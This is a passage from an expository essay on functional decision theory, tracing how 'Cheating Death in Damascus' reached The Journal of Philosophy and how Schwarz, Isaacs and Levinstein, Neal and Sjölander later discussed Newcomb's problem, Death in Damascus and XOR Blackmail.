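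If the agent starts from the 20% figure, shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, so CDT seems to recommend shooting. But two-thirds of people who shoot have the lesion. If she became sure that she would shoot, she would have to lower her estimate of shooting's value to about −17. Egan concludes that CDT recommends an act that the agent confidently expects to do harm.

Armendt replies that Egan combines advice from one moment with beliefs from another. CDT endorses shooting given the agent's initial beliefs, but once she notices this and comes to expect a miss, CDT endorses holding fire. In Armendt's view, the intuition that shooting is irrational is what someone concludes after taking that first step of deliberation, when CDT also endorses not shooting.

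This is a good answer to Egan, but Levinstein and Soares have a different objection. They let the agent finish deliberating. She reaches equilibrium when shooting and not shooting are both worth 0, which requires a 25% credence that she has the lesion. With the frequencies in the story, she has that credence when she is about 32% confident that she will shoot. The two percentages are the same only if the correlation is nearly perfect, meaning almost everyone who shoots has the lesion and almost nobody else does. In that case, an agent who decides by flipping a weighted mental coin shoots 25% of the time, nearly always misses, and averages about −7.5. Someone who never shoots gets 0, and Levinstein and Soares think it is irrational to do predictably worse than that.

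A causal decision theorist can answer, as she did about Carl, that the agent's choice doesn't cause the lesion. At equilibrium the agent thinks she is three times as likely to hit as to miss, and at those odds neither option is better.

FDT has difficulty with the case for a different reason. If the lesion influenced the output of the agent's algorithm as it influences her act in the causal graph, an FDT agent would reason as a causal decision theorist does. Levinstein and Soares say that the lesion can't influence the output, because FDT is a mathematical function whose output is fixed once its inputs are. For the lesion to affect whether people shoot, something other than the function must sometimes control what they do. The story doesn't specify what, so Levinstein and Soares supply that detail themselves.

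In their version, everyone comes hard-wired with one of two algorithms. With probability *y*, the first shoots automatically, and with the same probability the second automatically holds fire. The rest of the time both do whatever FDT recommends. Someone with the lesion has the first algorithm with probability *x*, and someone without it has the second with probability *x*. FDT's recommendation matters only in the remaining 1 − *y* of cases, and in those the chance of a lesion is still 20%. Recommending that the agent hold fire adds 0, and recommending that she shoot adds

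(1 − y) × [0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10] = 2 − 2y

This is positive whenever the function has any control at all, so FDT says to shoot.

"Cheating Death in Damascus" concedes that people who shoot may still end up worse off on average than people who don't. It gives no example, but one is easy to construct. Suppose *y* is 90%, *x* is 8/9, and everyone in the population is wired in this way. If FDT returns "hold fire", 80% of people with the lesion and 10% of the rest shoot, as in Joyce's story, and the average result across the population is −4. If FDT returns "shoot", the figures rise to 90% and 20%, and the average improves slightly to −3.8, even though the people who shoot average about −11 and everyone else gets 0.

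The example also shows that, in the paper's version of the story, no values of *x* and *y* can reproduce Joyce's frequencies if everyone follows FDT whenever they can and it returns "shoot". The proportion of people with the lesion who shoot and the proportion of people without it who shoot would have to add up to at least 100%, but Joyce's add up to 90%. His population must therefore include people who do not follow FDT, or whose lesion works in some other way.

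Filling in the details differently gives the opposite answer. Joyce says that not everyone has the nerve to pull the trigger, so suppose the lesion affects whether people can carry out a decision to shoot. If an agent's function returns "shoot", she has an 80% chance of shooting if she has the lesion and a 10% chance if she doesn't. Returning "shoot" is then worth 0.2 × 0.8 × (−30) + 0.8 × 0.1 × 10, or −4, so under FDT she should not shoot. A causal decision theorist who treated *deciding* to shoot as her option would get the same result. Levinstein and Soares accept that different versions of the story can have different correct answers, and say that none they know of creates a problem for FDT.

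Their defence of shooting resembles an argument that causal decision theorists use against them. According to Lu, Joyce says that comparing the earnings of one-boxers and two-boxers is misleading, because the two-boxers had less money in front of them and their choice didn't cause that. Levinstein and Soares say that shooters do worse because of factors outside FDT's control. They count the contents of box B as within its control and the lesion as outside it, because the prediction depends on the output of the agent's function and the lesion doesn't. A causal decision theorist counts both as outside her control. Each side uses its own graph to decide which comparisons of earnings are fair, so FDT agents' higher earnings in the Death cases will persuade only people who already accept the logical arrows in the FDT graph.

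## How "Cheating Death in Damascus" reached The Journal of Philosophy

MIRI announced "Cheating Death in Damascus" in March 2017, and The Journal of Philosophy published it in May 2020. In between, Levinstein and Soares presented it at a workshop and revised it. The main FDT paper did not pass peer review during that time.

Soares was MIRI's executive director when the paper came out. MIRI introduced Ben Levinstein, an academic philosopher, as a decision theorist at Rutgers and the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign. That December he was a speaker at a meeting on the mathematical study of belief and evidence, and PhilEvents' *Kent Formal Epistemology Conference* lists only Illinois as his affiliation. Unlike the main paper, whose authors both worked at MIRI, this one had an author from academic philosophy, the field its referees would come from.

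The workshop version of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which acknowledges MIRI's support, lists Soares first, and the journal version lists Levinstein first. The journal version's order is alphabetical, so it may not reflect who contributed more. There is no public record of how much of the paper Levinstein wrote.

### The workshop

The Formal Epistemology Workshop (2016) called for complete papers of up to 6,000 words, prepared for blind review, by 1 December 2016. The scientific committee had 28 members, including Lara Buchak and Kenny Easwaran, who both work on decision theory. If Levinstein and Soares submitted in the ordinary way, they had a full paper by then and specialists judged it without seeing their names, which is a stricter check than many workshops make. The workshop met at the University of Washington in Seattle from 26 to 28 May 2017. PhilEvents' *Formal Epistemology Workshop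 (FEW) 2017* lists the logician Johan van Benthem among the speakers.

In "Cheating Death in Damascus," Levinstein and Soares claim that each rival to FDT goes wrong in at least one case. In its March announcement, MIRI went further and said that FDT "outperforms all earlier theories in utility gained" in every case the paper considers. The paper doesn't support this, because an EDT agent does as well as an FDT agent in all three cases about Death, and a CDT agent does as well in XOR Blackmail.

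The announcement also names a case called "asteroids" among those in which CDT fails, but MIRI did not describe the case, and it appears in neither the workshop version nor the later journal manuscript. Levinstein and Soares may have cut it from an earlier draft.

### Soares answers a game theorist

On 7 April 2017 Soares replied to an anonymous acquaintance in MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017). The acquaintance liked the paper but wanted to defend mainstream game theory, and suggested that nobody's decision theory was wrong. In the acquaintance's view, people had merely failed to formalize problems with accurate predictors, and game theorists would get the right answers once somebody did. Soares disagreed, because game theorists say it is rational to defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, whereas two FDT agents who know each other's theory cooperate.

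The acquaintance had a better objection to Death in Damascus. Game theorists normally assume that an agent has correct beliefs about what she will do and makes the best response to those beliefs. If Death never misses, a CDT agent can't do both, which suggested to the acquaintance that the problem was inconsistent. Soares answered that this depends on what counts as the best response. An FDT agent expects to stay and expects Death in Damascus, but she still thinks staying is best because she believes Death would have been in Aleppo if she had decided to go there, so she satisfies both assumptions. The reply shows that FDT handles the problem better than CDT does, but only to someone who already accepts FDT's way of working out what would have happened.

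The acquaintance also suspected that CDT would return an error or cycle through beliefs forever, rather than send anyone to Aleppo. Soares agreed that the simplest form of CDT would crash or loop, and said that the paper should have been more explicit about this. In a passage that appears in the journal manuscript but not the workshop version, Levinstein and Soares raise the possibility that CDT gives no verdict, and set it aside because a general theory of rational action has to give one. The addition may well have come from the April exchange.

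In XOR Blackmail, the acquaintance thought refusing was the best strategy beforehand but paying was best once the letter had arrived. Soares replied that the chance of termites is the same whether or not the homeowner would pay, so being willing to pay the $1,000 only changes the circumstances in which she gets a letter.

In his reply, Soares counts the $1,000 only when the house is sound, so he avoids the error in the paper's calculation. That error remained through two years of revision and appears as equations in the manuscript.

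A note in the conversation credits Levinstein with a comparison to backward induction, in which game theorists work out a game from its last move. They often have to ask what a rational player would do at a point that rational players would never reach. An FDT agent does something similar when she decides how she would answer a letter sent to a sound house, though her refusal means no such letter will come.

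Soares also defended views that he and Levinstein kept out of the paper. He said that he would take one box even if he could see the million, because "I want to be the kind of agent that sees two full boxes". The acquaintance granted that FDT is the best theory to adopt in advance, but thought that someone already in the situation who cares about her own life from then on should follow CDT. Soares accepted that no argument could persuade a strict CDT agent on problems that began in her past, because CDT is internally consistent. He addresses his case to people who have not settled on a theory.

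To persuade them, he used a blackmail problem from his 2015 preprint with Fallenstein. A researcher who has an AI system's source code can release a virus that will cost the researcher and the system $150 million each unless the system pays $100 million. The researcher releases it only if he is confident that the system will pay. The system has a chance to rewrite itself after the researcher obtains the code and before he decides. A CDT system still pays, whereas an FDT system refuses.

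MIRI noted that some of Soares's positions in the conversation were stronger than FDT requires. The paper left them out, so he and Levinstein did not have to defend them to a referee.

The two also discussed how to measure similarity between algorithms, a question the paper leaves open. The acquaintance proposed treating two agents' choices as random draws from distributions that share some parameters, while allowing for what each agent has learned separately. Soares thought this was general enough if any program could generate the distribution. He warned that two agents who model each other can get stuck in a loop. MIRI's researchers had a technique for avoiding such loops, but they had worked it out for CDT agents because they had no general method for calculating what follows from a logical falsehood.

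### Changes in the manuscript

The anonymized journal manuscript of *Cheating Death in Damascus* is undated, though a number in the web address of one copy suggests late August 2019. The manuscript contains the same eight cases as the workshop version and adds the variant of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor bases its prediction on eye color.

That addition was part of the most important revision. In the workshop version, Levinstein and Soares inferred from the predictor's accuracy that she must run an algorithm very like the agent's, and they stated that Death runs a copy. In the manuscript, they *assume* that the prediction depends on the agent's algorithm and offer the copy as one way to fill in the details of the case. They needed the assumption because a predictor can be accurate without modelling anyone's reasoning, like the one who looks at people's eyes. They also added the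 formula for an agent who is unsure which graph is correct.

The manuscript also defines FDT differently. The workshop version defines it directly by what would follow if the function FDT returned a given act. The manuscript starts with "MyAlgorithm", whatever procedure the agent actually uses, and then narrows the discussion to agents who follow FDT. This makes it clearer that FDT could advise people who don't already follow it.

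Another revision concerns the mental coin that a CDT agent flips in Death in Damascus. The workshop version appealed to accurate self-knowledge to justify weighting the coin to match her credences. In the manuscript, flipping a coin is one of her options, and the authors argue that no other weighting would leave her content. In a note, they say that if she chose a coin with a 60% chance of keeping her in Damascus, staying would look more attractive. In fact, fleeing would look more attractive, because Death would then be in Damascus with a probability of 60%, making staying worth $400 and fleeing $599. Their argument still holds, because she would no longer be indifferent between the cities and would want to drop the coin.

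Some of the changes are corrections. The manuscript credits the smoking lesion to Brian Skyrms instead of Gibbard and Harper. It also adds the agent's predisposition to the causal graph for XOR Blackmail, which previously did not represent what the predictor was predicting.

The two versions differ slightly in what they concede. The workshop version says that Newcomb's problem can't count as "convincing in either direction", while the manuscript says that it is not "dispositive", meaning that it can't settle the dispute. Both add that if FDT becomes the consensus, one-boxing should too. The workshop version ends by saying that somebody must develop a theory of logical impossibility. The manuscript also allows for "some reformulation" of FDT that wouldn't need one, which is close to what Schwarz had suggested.

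The abstract changed later than the rest of the paper. Levinstein and Soares wrote in 2017 that EDT and CDT "both face fatal counterexamples", and the manuscript's abstract still has those words. In the published abstract of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, the two theories only "face counterexamples". This wording is fairer to them, but it is unknown whether a referee, an editor or the authors wanted it. The published abstract is also less frank about FDT, because it drops the final sentence of the earlier abstracts, a warning that a full statement of FDT would need a theory of logical counterfactuals and of similarity between algorithms.

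Rob Bensinger announced in MIRI's *November 2019 Newsletter* (25 November 2019) that The Journal of Philosophy had accepted the paper. He described the journal as "previously voted the second-highest-quality journal in philosophy". Such a vote measures a journal's reputation among the voters, and few philosophers would dispute that this journal's reputation is high. The article appeared in volume 117, issue 5, pages 237 to 266.

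### The accepted paper against the six complaints

Schwarz's post came out more than a year after the workshop, so the article was not written as a reply to him. His complaints about the main paper are still a useful test of the article, because they show what one specialist thought a publishable defence of FDT would need. The table compares the journal manuscript with those complaints.

| Complaint about the main paper | What Levinstein and Soares do | Result |
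|---|---|---|
| It confuses supposing an act with supposing an output of FDT | Define FDT by the algorithm's output, but sometimes slip back into supposing the act | Mostly met |
| It doesn't explain how to assign probabilities on an impossible supposition | Say that no full theory exists and leave the matter to later work | Conceded |
| It wrongly claims Joyce's representation theorem for FDT | Claim no theorem | Met by omission |
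| It has no neutral measure on which FDT agents "outperform" others | Keep the word and offer no measure | Stands |
| It ignores Gauthier and Fisher | Name Gauthier, Meacham and Spohn as forerunners, without comparing their theories with FDT, and omit Fisher | Partly met |
| Its criticisms of CDT and EDT are unoriginal, superficial or mistaken | Add new cases and engage with Joyce's version of CDT, but still call the counterexamples "uncontroversially fatal" | Partly met |

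The slips in the first row are fairly harmless. For example, Levinstein and Soares write that if the agent fled to Aleppo she would die and lose $1, but they add that this holds in the counterfactual where her algorithm returns "flee". A reader can tell which supposition they mean, while Schwarz could not always tell in the main paper.

The treatment of earlier work barely improved. The 2017 workshop version has the same three names, so the authors did not add them because of Schwarz's criticism. As in the main paper's preprint, they cite Gauthier's 1994 article instead of his book. At least one good journal was willing to publish a defence of FDT that says almost nothing about how the theory differs from its predecessors.

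The last row shows the largest improvement. Levinstein and Soares avoid both mistakes that Schwarz singled out, one about what an EDT agent must do when she is certain of her act and the other about CDT's supposed reliance on impossible scenarios. They explain CDT in Lewis and Joyce's terms before turning to Pearl's graphs, and they defend CDT against Egan in Psychopath Button. Schwarz would still reject some of their conclusions. He had already published a reply to "Dicing with Death", the source of Random Coin.

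Levinstein and Soares also leave out Parfit's Hitchhiker and Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, both of which are central to the main paper. The homeowner in XOR Blackmail learns something important before she chooses, but FDT and CDT both recommend that she keep her money. The article therefore has no case in which FDT recommends paying for a benefit someone knows she already has, the kind of advice Schwarz called insane. In a note, Levinstein and Soares say that their favored version of FDT has "a few more important differences" from CDT, and that these need not concern the reader.

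### How much the two decisions show

Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten submissions to a journal is good, and that the journal accepts 15% of the good ones and 3% of the others. Its overall acceptance rate is then 4.2%, which fits Schwarz's estimate of under 5%. A rejection lowers the probability that a paper is good from 10% to about 9%, while an acceptance raises it to about 36%. On these numbers, the acceptance is real evidence for the Damascus article, but the rejection is almost no evidence against the main paper. Schwarz's published reasons are much more informative than the editors' decision.

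The acceptance shows that a philosophy journal would publish a defence of FDT, and one by an author from MIRI, but not why this paper succeeded where the main paper failed. The argument was different, the referees were probably different, and so presumably was the journal. Levinstein had also replaced Yudkowsky as Soares's co-author. Levinstein's name should not have influenced referees who read an anonymized manuscript, but MIRI had put the paper online under the same title in 2017, so any referee could have found out who wrote it. His knowledge of the field could have helped whether or not they did. Separating these explanations would require something like the main paper's argument rewritten by an academic philosopher, or the Damascus argument submitted by Soares alone.

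The narrower argument and clearer presentation are still the most likely explanation for the acceptance, because they match the reasons Schwarz gave for the rejection. He had not ruled out publishing the main paper after further revision, so the acceptance does not contradict his judgement. It also does not show that the referees agreed with everything in the main paper, since they could recommend the Damascus article without deciding whether someone who can see the million should still leave the $1,000 behind.

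## Who has cited functional decision theory since 2017, and for what

The main FDT paper still appears to be only a preprint. Yudkowsky and Soares posted it on arXiv on 13 October 2017 and revised it on 22 May 2018, and the arXiv record gives no journal reference. In September 2024, the computer science bibliography dblp listed it only as a preprint. dblp might miss an article in a philosophy journal, but people who write about FDT also cite the preprint. Neal's recent *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026), for example, quotes the 2018 version.

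Citation counts are a poor way to compare the main paper with "Cheating Death in Damascus". Crossref, which registers identifiers for most journal articles, counts citations only to works in its own register, so it leaves out the main paper, whose identifier comes from another agency, DataCite. Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar collect references from preprints and dissertations as well as journals, so they tend to find more citations, but they may count two versions of a paper separately. Authors do cite different versions. Lu, for example, cites "Cheating Death in Damascus" by its 2017 date, from before the journal accepted it.

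A citation count also gives a footnote the same weight as ten pages of criticism. Lu mentions FDT only in a footnote listing four works that discuss Ahmed's "Dicing with Death". Three of them propose a replacement for CDT, and two of those three are the FDT papers. Lu complains that most of the few authors who mention Ahmed's argument assume he has refuted CDT. Lu therefore cites the FDT papers as examples of a hasty reaction to Ahmed, and does not assess FDT itself.

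### A foil for evidential decision theory

*Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024), published in the refereed journal Philosophers' Imprint, gives FDT a larger role but does not defend it. Because Levinstein also co-wrote the Damascus article, the citation is weak evidence that FDT has reached new philosophers. It does show that a defender of CDT or EDT can learn from FDT without accepting it.

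David Lewis objected in 1981 that EDT recommends managing the news and "commends the ostrich as rational". Isaacs and Levinstein agree with him about EDT but deny that Newcomb's problem proves it, because an FDT agent also takes one box, but not to manage the news. They make the same point about Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory, which says an agent should do whatever she would, at the beginning of her life, have wanted to bind herself to do.

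To show where FDT differs from EDT, they borrow a formulation from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow. It divides the facts about the world into those that are causally downstream of the agent's act, C, and all the rest, K:

EDT: V(A) = Σ_K P(K | A) × Σ_C P(C | K, A) × u(K, C, A)

CDT: U(A) = Σ_K P(K) × Σ_C P(C | K, A) × u(K, C, A)

The formulas differ only in the first probability, which depends on the act under EDT but not under CDT. According to Isaacs and Levinstein, an FDT agent uses the second formula but divides facts between K and C differently. She counts a fact as downstream if it depends on the output of her decision procedure, whether or not her act causes it. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction therefore belongs to K for a CDT agent and to C for an FDT agent.

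This formula introduces FDT more simply than either of the original papers did, and it makes the theory look much closer to CDT than to EDT. A causal decision theorist can't accuse FDT of managing the news, but can still object, as Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge, that it relies on the wrong counterfactuals, gives the wrong verdicts or has bad metaphysics. The formula also doesn't answer the hardest question, which is how to determine which facts are downstream of a procedure.

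Isaacs and Levinstein then offer their own case, Torture, in which they think EDT really does behave like the ostrich. John's captors have tossed a fair coin. They will free him if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. They twice show him a light that matches the coin 90% of the time, green for heads and red for tails. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the device so that any later light will be red. They erase his memory between the two rounds, and he is sure he will make the same choice each time he sees red. He is now looking at a red light.

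If John doesn't pay, he should be 90% confident that the coin landed tails. If he does pay, he may have seen red in the first round, in which case the second red light adds no evidence and tails is still 90% likely. Or he may have seen green and then red, in which case the two lights cancel out and tails is only 50% likely. He can't tell which, so paying lowers his confidence that he will be tortured to somewhere below 90%. If he weighs each red light that he might be looking at by its probability, his confidence falls to about 87%. An EDT agent who cares enough about avoiding torture will pay for this reduction.

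Under CDT, John keeps his dollar because paying can't affect how the coin landed, and under FDT he keeps it because the output of his decision procedure can't affect it either. FDT is useful to Isaacs and Levinstein here because it disagrees with EDT about Torture even though it agrees with EDT about Newcomb's problem. A one-boxer therefore can't dismiss the disagreement about Torture as part of the old dispute over Newcomb's problem, as they could if only CDT disagreed with EDT.

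Isaacs and Levinstein also consider a case they call Optional Newcomb, in which an EDT agent pays $1 so that nobody will tell her what is in the opaque box. It closely resembles the blindfold case that Yudkowsky and Soares use against EDT in the main paper. Isaacs and Levinstein find it less troubling than Torture because the agent is paying to prevent a bad decision later. She knows that if she learns what is in the box she will take both, which she now regards as a mistake. In Torture, John has no later decision to protect. On this view, Torture is a stronger example against EDT than the one Yudkowsky and Soares chose.

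Torture has its own weakness, which its inventors discuss at length. Some philosophers hold that a person who is unsure what time it is learns nothing more about the world from "I am seeing a red light now" than from "I see a red light at some point". On that view, John has learned only that at least one light is red. His probability of torture is then about 84% whether he pays or not, so an EDT agent keeps the dollar. Isaacs and Levinstein reply that the view has a peculiar consequence. Suppose each green light were replaced by the sequence green, green, red, and each red light by green, red, red. John would be certain to see both colors, so on this view he could learn nothing about the coin from the lights. Many philosophers consider this a reason to reject the view, but an evidential decision theorist who holds it for other reasons can use it to answer Torture.

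### Newcomb's Revenge

By April 2023, Schwarz had returned to FDT in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, after teaching the problem to undergraduates. He noticed that few of the one-boxers in the class reasoned as EDT recommends. They thought that committing yourself to taking one box makes it likely that the million will be there. After some discussion, many of these students, who had apparently not heard of FDT, agreed that their argument also supported leaving the $1,000 when both boxes are transparent. EDT rejects that verdict. FDT accepts it, and Schwarz considers it one of the theory's hardest verdicts to believe.

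Like Joyce, he accepts that someone who knows about the predictor in advance should commit herself to taking one box if she can. He even grants, at least for the sake of argument, that a perfectly rational agent could always do this. But he says that when the time comes, she would only be carrying out an earlier plan, not *deciding* to take one box.

Schwarz groups FDT with Fisher's disposition-based theory and Meacham's cohesive theory. He says these theories generalise the suggestion that everybody should become a one-boxer in case they meet a predictor. As he describes them, they tell an agent to choose the acts that agents who do well are disposed to choose. He objects that whether one-boxers do well depends on what else is in their environment.

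His example is Newcomb's Revenge. An agent again chooses between taking only an opaque box and taking both boxes, but this time a demon has predicted what she would do in the *original* problem. He left the opaque box empty if he predicted that she would take one box there, and put $1 million in it if he predicted that she would take both. Everyone, including an FDT agent, takes both boxes here. Someone who would one-box in the original problem leaves with $1,000, and someone who would two-box leaves with $1,001,000.

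With perfect predictors, a one-boxer is $999,000 better off than a two-boxer in Newcomb's problem and $1,000,000 worse off in Newcomb's Revenge. If an agent were equally likely to face either, she would do very slightly better as a two-boxer. Schwarz sees no reason to think either problem is more likely.

He expects defenders of FDT to call Newcomb's Revenge unfair, and doesn't see why it is any less fair than Newcomb's problem. The main paper contains an answer. Yudkowsky and Soares call a dilemma fair only if the outcome depends on how the agent behaves in that dilemma, and the demon's payment depends on how she would behave in a different one. But this only excludes Newcomb's Revenge from the cases in which they claim FDT does well. It doesn't help a person deciding what kind of agent to be, who will lose the million whether or not the demon was fair. An agent who chose her whole policy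 in advance, as in Dai's theory, would have to consider how likely she was to meet each predictor, and might two-box in Newcomb's problem if she expected to meet enough demons.

A commenter on the post made what seems to be the better reply, arguing that situations like Newcomb's problem are common while vengeful demons are rare. The commenter's reason was that people constantly judge one another's character to decide whom to trust, and offer more to those they think won't take advantage. Schwarz agreed that this might be so if people cared only about money, pleasure or years in prison. But he thought that real people also care about integrity, reputation and the person they are dealing with, and that these concerns give an ordinary causal decision theorist enough reason to be trustworthy. The dispute is therefore partly empirical, and neither side offered evidence about how often such situations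 arise among people who care only about themselves.

### A predictor who uses statistics

The two most recent discussions are by statisticians, Neal at the University of Toronto and Arvid Sjölander at the Karolinska Institutet, a medical university in Sweden. Both posted their papers in the summer of 2026. They approach the subject differently from philosophers, in that both ask how the predictor arrives at his predictions. Two papers are too few to show that interest in FDT is growing faster outside philosophy than inside it.

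Neal blames 57 years of disagreement over Newcomb's problem on philosophers' failure to make it concrete. He describes a predictor who could exist today, who sorts people into categories by ordinary observation and finds out how earlier members of each category chose. Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, diet and reading. For example, if half of the participants come from each group, and 80% of the Norwegians take one box while 80% of the Italians take two, a predictor who goes only by group will be right about 80% of the one-boxers and 80% of the two-boxers.

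That is easily accurate enough for EDT and CDT to disagree. If a participant doesn't know which category the predictor has put her in and thinks of herself as typical, her expected value under EDT is $800,000 for taking one box and $201,000 for taking both. Neal thinks she should take both, because whatever she has in common with the people in the predictor's records has already affected the box.

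Neal then asks what an FDT agent should do, and finds a difficulty with each possible answer. She might take both boxes, because a predictor who only checks which group she belongs to hasn't modelled her decision function. Levinstein and Soares had already accepted this answer for a predictor who goes by eye color. But the average two-boxer leaves the town with $201,000 and the average one-boxer with $800,000. Neal argues that if ending up poorer in Newcomb's problem counts against CDT, ending up poorer here should count equally against FDT.

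A defender of FDT can point out that within each group the two-boxers are $1,000 richer, and that one-boxers do better on average only because more of them belong to the group whose boxes the predictor fills. This is a good answer, but it is very close to the one causal decision theorists give in the original problem, that one-boxers are richer only because they had more money in front of them. The defender has to rely on subjunctive dependence to accept the answer in one case and reject it in the other, so average earnings give no independent support for FDT.

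Suppose instead that the FDT agent takes one box. She might reason that the people in the predictor's records also had decision functions, and that if hers had returned something else, theirs would have too. Neal calls this "a rather extravagant hypothetical" and doesn't pursue it. Whether it is extravagant depends on how many of those people decided as she does. If most did, a different output from her function could change what the majority of her group chose, and therefore the prediction, but it would change neither if only a few did. The Damascus article offers no measure of similarity between algorithms, so it gives her no way to tell which case she is in.

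Neal illustrates the same difficulty with what he calls the impersonal Newcomb problem. The predictor studies a sample of a population, makes one prediction for the whole population, and fills the opaque box either for everyone or for no one. The participants know that 80% of the population makes the same choice, but not which choice it is. Someone who considers herself typical is 80% confident that she belongs to the majority, so EDT recommends one box. Yet in any given population the two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers, so the "why aren't you rich?" argument doesn't work against them. If FDT recommends one box in this case, it can't be because one-boxers end up richer than two-boxers in the same population.

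Neal argues that a predictor could be almost never wrong about human beings only by simulating their thoughts in detail. If consciousness depends only on how a mind functions, the simulated person is conscious too, and a participant can't tell whether she is the real one or the simulation. Suppose she thinks the two equally likely and wants the real participant to get the money. If she is the simulation, taking one box *causes* the predictor to put in the million. If she is real, it costs her $1,000. The average gain from taking one box is $499,500, so CDT recommends it, as FDT does. Neal concludes that FDT is unnecessary even in the case that suits it best.

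LessWrong users had argued over a similar idea in connection with Schwarz's blackmail case. Neal turns it into a dilemma for FDT as a whole. If the predictor works from categories, two-boxing is right, and if the predictor simulates the participant, CDT already recommends one-boxing. Neal admits there may be a middle ground, where a simulation is too accurate to count as using categories but not accurate enough to be conscious. He finds it hard to say whether there is, because people understand so little about consciousness.

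The dilemma is much less convincing for agents that aren't human. Neal stipulates that the participants in the standard problem are people, and discusses artificial ones only briefly. The prisoner's dilemma between programs that MIRI's researchers studied is the sort of intermediate case he was looking for. Each program cooperates after finding a proof about the other, without simulating it, so neither has any reason to suspect that it is a simulation. Neal's argument therefore wouldn't lead a CDT agent in either program's place to cooperate.

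Neal also has an argument that threatens the Death cases, although he develops it for a different problem, Ahmed's "Newcomb insurance". In this problem, the participant first takes one box or two and then bets on whether the predictor was right. For a CDT agent planning both steps together, the choice comes down to two plans. Taking one box and betting that the predictor was wrong pays $75 whatever he predicted. Taking two boxes and making the same bet pays $175 if he predicted one box and loses $25 if he predicted two. As in Death in Damascus, whichever plan she leans towards makes the other look better.

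Neal pictures a CDT agent with a button that switches her choice and a hidden timer that will make it final. She keeps pressing the button, so her final choice depends on exactly when the timer stops. To predict that choice even 80% of the time, the predictor would need to simulate the whole person, because a stray thought about dinner or an uncomfortable chair could alter the timing. Neal infers that she randomises whether or not she means to, so a problem that forbids randomising prevents her from using CDT.

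Neal suggests checking whether the argument carries over to other unstable problems, such as one by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer in which a seller puts $3 in each box he predicts a buyer won't purchase. If it carries over to Random Coin, then Death can foresee the agent's free choice of city only by simulating her in every detail. Levinstein and Soares could reply that they stipulated a perfect predictor and that a general theory of rational choice must cover even far-fetched cases. Neal would answer that people's intuitions about a case are not very reliable until they can picture how it works, and Levinstein and Soares need those intuitions to be reliable.

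### Putting the decision rule in the graph

Other authors have worked on the formal side of FDT. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), an early attempt to build on the theory, presents it as a way to bring "embedded agency", the idea that an agent is part of the world she reasons about, into decision theory. Its model includes a variable, FDT(x), for the output of the agent's decision function, where x is the problem's entire structure. When the agent considers a different output, she also revises her beliefs about correlated decision functions and about anything those functions control.

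The paper says FDT's biggest open problem is the lack of any method for detecting these dependencies from raw data. Yudkowsky and Soares had said much the same in 2017, so the theory had made no progress on this point. The paper also claims that FDT is the only framework to include such dependencies. That is no longer true, if it ever was, because later authors have put a variable for the agent's decision rule into their causal graphs without adopting FDT.

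In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) objects that decision theorists often say one theory outperforms another without defining good performance. One of his examples comes from the Damascus article, in which Levinstein and Soares state that EDT gets Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus right and CDT gets them wrong. Schwarz had made the same complaint about the main paper. Sjölander, whose background is in medical statistics, evidently found that the published article had not addressed it.

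He proposes to define a decision theory's performance from the point of view of a policy-maker who could cause everyone in a population to follow it, perhaps by educating them. The score of a theory *d* is the average utility that would result, which he writes as E(U(d)). To calculate it, he adds a variable, D, for the theory that each agent follows. He notes that D is similar in spirit to the node for the decision algorithm in Levinstein and Soares's graph, and to a "decision rule variable" that MacDermott and colleagues proposed in 2023. He thinks neither group distinguished properly between what an agent believes and what is objectively the case.

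In Sjölander's graph for Newcomb's problem, D has one arrow to the agent's act and another to the prediction. The second arrow represents the possibility that a person's decision theory affects something the predictor can observe, such as her eye movements or brain activity. Let *x* be the small prize, *z* the large one, and Δ the amount by which the probability of a two-box prediction would rise if everyone followed CDT instead of EDT. Provided the predictor is accurate enough for EDT to recommend one box, CDT scores higher when

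Δ < x/z

With the usual prizes, x/z is 0.001. If the predictor uses only traits that a person's decision theory can't affect, such as her age, then Δ is zero and the population does better under CDT. If changing the theory would change the predictions by more than a tenth of a percentage point, the population does better under EDT.

Sjölander scores EDT, CDT and a theory of his own, but not FDT. Under his "personal decision theory", each agent should maximise her own expected utility, whereas he takes CDT to require maximising the average for the population she belongs to. Many causal decision theorists would say they had always meant the former, and Sjölander suspects that some authors did. He proves that if agents' beliefs are correct and the theory they follow affects their utility only through their acts, CDT does at least as well as EDT, and personal decision theory does at least as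 well as any other theory. Newcomb's problem violates the second condition whenever there is an arrow from D to the prediction.

This measure can also be applied to FDT. An FDT agent compares what would happen if her procedure returned "one box" with what would happen if it returned "two boxes". The first output gains her *z* × Δ on average from the change in the prediction, and the second gains her *x*. She therefore takes one box exactly when Δ is greater than *x*/*z*. If she knows Δ, and the prediction responds only to the act a theory recommends, as Sjölander assumes, then FDT matches CDT where CDT wins and EDT where EDT wins. Yudkowsky and Soares claimed something close to this for FDT in fair dilemmas, but the measure used here comes from Sjölander, who has no stake in the theory.

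A causal decision theorist needn't be troubled by this. The policy-maker acts before the predictor does, so by CDT's own standard she should spread whichever theory has the higher score. It doesn't follow that a participant already standing in front of the boxes should act on that theory, and Sjölander doesn't argue that it does. He also bases the arrow from D to the prediction on his reading of the story. Like the earlier papers, his gives no procedure for discovering such an arrow from data.

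### How far XOR Blackmail has travelled

Some work has taken up XOR Blackmail more readily than functional decision theory, the theory it came with. Sjölander lists the case with Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus among the exotic cases on which decision theories disagree, but he names only EDT and CDT as particularly influential theories.

CDT also tells the homeowner not to pay, so a causal decision theorist can use the case against EDT without accepting FDT's notion of subjunctive dependence or worrying about impossible suppositions. She can't use Parfit's Hitchhiker or the transparent version of Newcomb's problem this way, because in both cases FDT recommends a different choice from CDT as well as EDT.

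In a footnote, Isaacs and Levinstein credit XOR Blackmail to Soares and Fallenstein and say that it supports Lewis's charge against EDT. They still prefer Torture, because it requires no exotic predictor, only a man who knows that he would make the same choice twice, and because John tampers with the signal himself to get better news. FDT has a larger role than XOR Blackmail in their article, while the reverse is true in Sjölander's.

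## Why few academic philosophers took up the theory

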